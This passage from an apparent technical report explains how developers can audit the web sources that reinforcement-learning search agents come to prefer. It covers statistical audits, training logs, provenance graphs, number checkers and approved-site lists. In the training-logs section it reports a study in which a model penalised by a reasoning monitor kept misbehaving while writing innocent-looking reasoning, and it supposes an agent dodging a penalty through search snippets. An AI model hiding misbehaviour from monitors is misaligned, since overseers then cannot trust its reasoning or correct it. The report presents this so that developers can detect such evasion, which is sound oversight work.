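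A developer can reduce these problems by using invented or very recent facts and by replacing the deleted page with an unrelated one of similar length. The test should also include a case where the evidence ought to matter. When Brilli and Georgila added a line that gave the right answer 95% of the time, accuracy rose to 96.2%, which showed that their test could detect when a model followed evidence.

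*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adds two more checks. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and measured changes in behaviour such as compliance with harmful requests. The first check compared two samples from the same unchanged model and found a difference of zero, as it should. The second used the known shares of harmful advice to find how strong a change had to be before the test detected it. To apply this second check to source preferences, a developer could train one copy of an agent with a bonus for citing content farms and see whether the test detects the change.

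An overall score can miss changes that affect only some behaviours. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of them clearly did. A source audit should therefore report medicine, news and other subjects separately. Kaplan also found that the model that reasons before answering seemed unaffected until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Reasoning might hide a change in source choice in the same way, so it makes sense to test agents with and without it.

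### Logs during training

A developer who trains an agent already has its trajectories, so tracking its sources takes little extra work. Useful measures include how many pages the agent opens, how widely they are spread across sites, and how often it stops after the first page that states an answer directly. The developer should calculate these on a fixed set of questions, because a change in the training questions could otherwise look like a change in the agent. An agent that comes to rely on fewer sites may have learned to go straight to official registers, so the developer also needs to know which sites it is using more.

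Developers can get an earlier warning from the rewards. If attempts that open content farms are right 62% of the time and other attempts at the same questions are right 55% of the time, GRPO is probably already pushing the agent towards content farms. The developer can then add questions that content farms answer incorrectly, before the habit becomes strong.

Turning these measures into rewards may be unwise. Kaplan recounts an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent. Similarly, an agent penalised for opening content farms might learn to take answers from their search snippets instead. Keeping some measures out of the reward gives the developer a chance of noticing this kind of evasion.

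### A worked audit

Suppose a developer wants to know whether reinforcement learning has taught an agent to prefer pages that state an answer directly over official records. The developer has copies of the agent from just before and just after this training, and writes 500 questions about invented events. For each question, a stored collection of pages includes an official record from which the agent can work out the answer, and a summary by an unknown publisher that gives the same answer in one sentence. Both pages are right, so a difference in accuracy can't explain which one the agent chooses.

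Both copies get the same instructions and search engine. The developer logs every query, every result with its rank and snippet, every page opened and the text the agent saw, the point at which it stopped, and its answer and citations. The main measure, chosen in advance, is how often the agent opens the official record before answering. The results might be:

| | Opened after training | Not opened after training | Total |
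|---|---|---|---|
| Opened before training | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Not opened before training | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 260 | 240 | 500 |

The share has fallen from 60% to 52%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the copies question by question, with a standard error of

√(variance of the differences / number of questions)

The difference is 1 on 90 questions, −1 on 50 and 0 on the rest, so the variance is about 0.27 and the standard error about 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 8 ± 4.6 points, which excludes zero. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated samples would have given a larger standard error of 3.1 points.

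An observed difference of about 4.6 points would therefore be just enough to exceed chance. But if the true difference were 4.6 points, the audit would miss it about half the time. Miller's formula for the smallest true difference that an audit will detect 80% of the time is

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · √((ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / n)

n is the number of questions, and K is the number of attempts each copy makes per question. ω² measures how much the true difference between the copies varies from question to question, and σ²_A and σ²_B measure how much each copy's results vary when it repeats a question. If ω² is 0.03 and σ²_A and σ²_B are each 0.12, δ is 6.5 points with one attempt per question and 3.8 points with four.

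Related questions weaken the evidence. Suppose the 500 questions are five questions about each of 100 bridges, and the differences for the same bridge have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error then grows by a factor of √3, to about 4.1 points, so the 8-point fall only just exceeds chance. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error.

A developer who tests 20 kinds of site for changes should expect about one to look significant at the 5% level even if nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers Holm's correction for this problem. With 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The 8-point fall would pass, since its p-value is about 0.001 if the questions are independent.

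The developer still has to find out what the agent learned, because its new queries might simply return the official record less often. To test this, the developer can give both copies of the agent identical search results in a random order. If the gap remains, the copies are choosing differently from the same list. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how a page's presentation affects its chance of being cited, similarly has models answer from stored pages.

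The trained copy may choose pages because they answer directly, or because of something about the unknown publishers. To find out which, the developer can swap the texts, so that the official site gives the one-sentence answer and the unknown site hosts the long record. If the trained copy now opens the official site more often than the untrained copy does, it has probably learned to choose direct answers. The developer can then make the one-sentence answers false. If the trained copy opens fewer records than the untrained copy but doesn't adopt more false answers, it may only have become more efficient.

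Even a clear result shows the effect of this whole stage of training, not of outcome reward alone. To isolate the reward's effect, the developer would need to train another copy from the same starting point with a different reward, as *MedAgent-R1* did. The standard errors also don't cover chance differences between training runs, so the developer would have to repeat the training to measure them.

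Programs can count the pages in these logs, but people still need to read some of them. If two copies each attempt 500 questions four times, they produce 4,000 trajectories. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 667 hours, or nearly 17 weeks of full-time work. A random sample of 200 would take about 33 hours. It would have an 87% chance of including a fault that occurs in 1% of trajectories, but only an 18% chance of including one that occurs in 0.1%. Anthropic warns that reviewers get tired and that different reviewers notice different things, and it recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week.

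### Linking claims to their evidence

Once people are using an agent, they need to check individual answers. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that a log of actions isn't enough, because it lists what the agent did without showing which evidence supports which claim. In an evaluation they cite of The AI Scientist, an agent that writes research papers, reviewers spent hours working through code and logs to find out why a paper claimed improved efficiency when computation had increased.

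Rasheed and colleagues propose that agents keep a provenance graph, a record that links each claim through the agent's reasoning to passages in its sources. Each link shows whether a passage supports or contradicts the claim. They suggest four measures:

- Coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- Soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
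- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

The answer "1932" could score full marks for coverage and soundness, since the travel site gives that year. Contradiction transparency would reveal a problem only if the agent had retrieved the text of the engineer's report. The measures also don't cover whether sources are independent. And the agent writes the reasoning in the graph, so that reasoning may not be how it reached its answer.

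Critics object that such records would be slow and expensive to produce. Rasheed and colleagues reply that checking a report afterwards can cost more than writing it, and that automated checks of a graph could take milliseconds per claim. Their paper argues for the approach but doesn't measure these savings in a working search agent.

Automated checks can do part of this oversight, as *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found for numbers in papers written by AI agents. The study compared the numbers with the agents' own result files, not with web pages. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only looks for a matching number would therefore miss most of these errors, just as searching a page for "1932" would accept a sentence about another bridge.

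Their stricter checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on the matching result:

score = shared words / (√(all distinct words in both) · √(words around the claim))

The checker also tries ten slightly different numbers in place of the real one. It certifies a claim only if the real number scores at least 0.12 and none of the substitutes scores as high. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result.

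| Method | Supported numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 |
| Strict checker | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 | 19 |

About 92% of the numbers that the strict checker certified were properly supported, but it certified only 23% of all claims, after adjusting for how the researchers chose their sample. Most of the numbers it didn't certify were also supported, so "not verified" doesn't mean "false". In a subset that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, the checker and Claude both accepted 52 numbers, and 51 of those were supported, so people could concentrate on the numbers that the two didn't both accept.

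Web pages would probably be harder to check than result files, because they describe facts in varied prose instead of exact labels. Even a certified claim can be wrong if its source is wrong.

### Reliability signals for readers

Readers rarely have time to inspect a provenance graph, but an agent could show them a short summary of the evidence. *From Validity to Inter-Subjectivity* (van der Sluis, 2025) argues that search platforms should show how widely other sources support a claim, whether anyone has challenged it, and whether a page presents only one side. The paper argues against platforms ruling on what is true, because this often takes expertise they don't have.

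The argument rests partly on two studies of how people judge information. In online forums on cooking, fashion, football and politics, users treated accuracy and completeness as shared standards rather than matters of taste. In an experiment with fictional disagreements, people were more likely to think one side was right when the source was an expert or the dispute concerned accuracy or completeness. These findings suggest that readers would see disagreement between sources as a reason to look further, but neither study tested signals attached to an AI agent's answers.

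A simple count of supporting pages could make an error more convincing. If four pages copied the travel site's claim, "1932" would get a label such as "supported by four sources". The signal would need to count original sources instead of pages, and show when they can't be traced. For the bridge, a more useful note would be "Four pages give 1932 without naming a source. The county engineer's report gives 1933."

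### Approved-site lists

A developer can also restrict an agent to a list of approved sites. This keeps out scam shops and most content farms, and helps against documents from invented institutions, such as those that persuaded Gemini Deep Research in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. The list identifies sites by web address, so the agent can't use an unknown site even if it has an impressive name.

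A list of approved sites removes good pages along with bad ones. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, restricting the products to their 25 most cited sites would have removed about 97% of the AI-generated pages, but also 76% of all citations. A real list would be longer and remove fewer citations, but it would still tend to leave out local newspapers, new sites and specialists who publish on their own. Anthropic's testers counted personal blogs among the better sources their agents were neglecting, and a list of established institutions would have excluded those blogs.

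Whoever writes the list also influences what people read. Search companies may favour their own sites, as Baidu's and ByteDance's AI products appear to, and publishers have a commercial interest in being included. Publishing the list and its criteria, and offering a way to appeal, would let outsiders object. The developer could also log the pages the list blocks and have people review a sample of them.

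An approved site can still be wrong. If the encyclopedia is on the list and the county's web server isn't, the agent will answer "1932", cite an approved site, and have no way to find the engineer's report. Some approved sites also host pages that their owners didn't write, such as sponsored articles.

Restricting an agent to a list of approved sites may also weaken its training. Like the agents that trained on Wikipedia, it gets little practice at identifying unreliable pages, so it may perform poorly if the developer later removes the list. Developers could more flexibly let the agent read any site but require it to look for stronger evidence when its answer depends on an unlisted one. If the list left out a reliable site, the agent would then usually have to run an extra search rather than miss the only page with the right answer.
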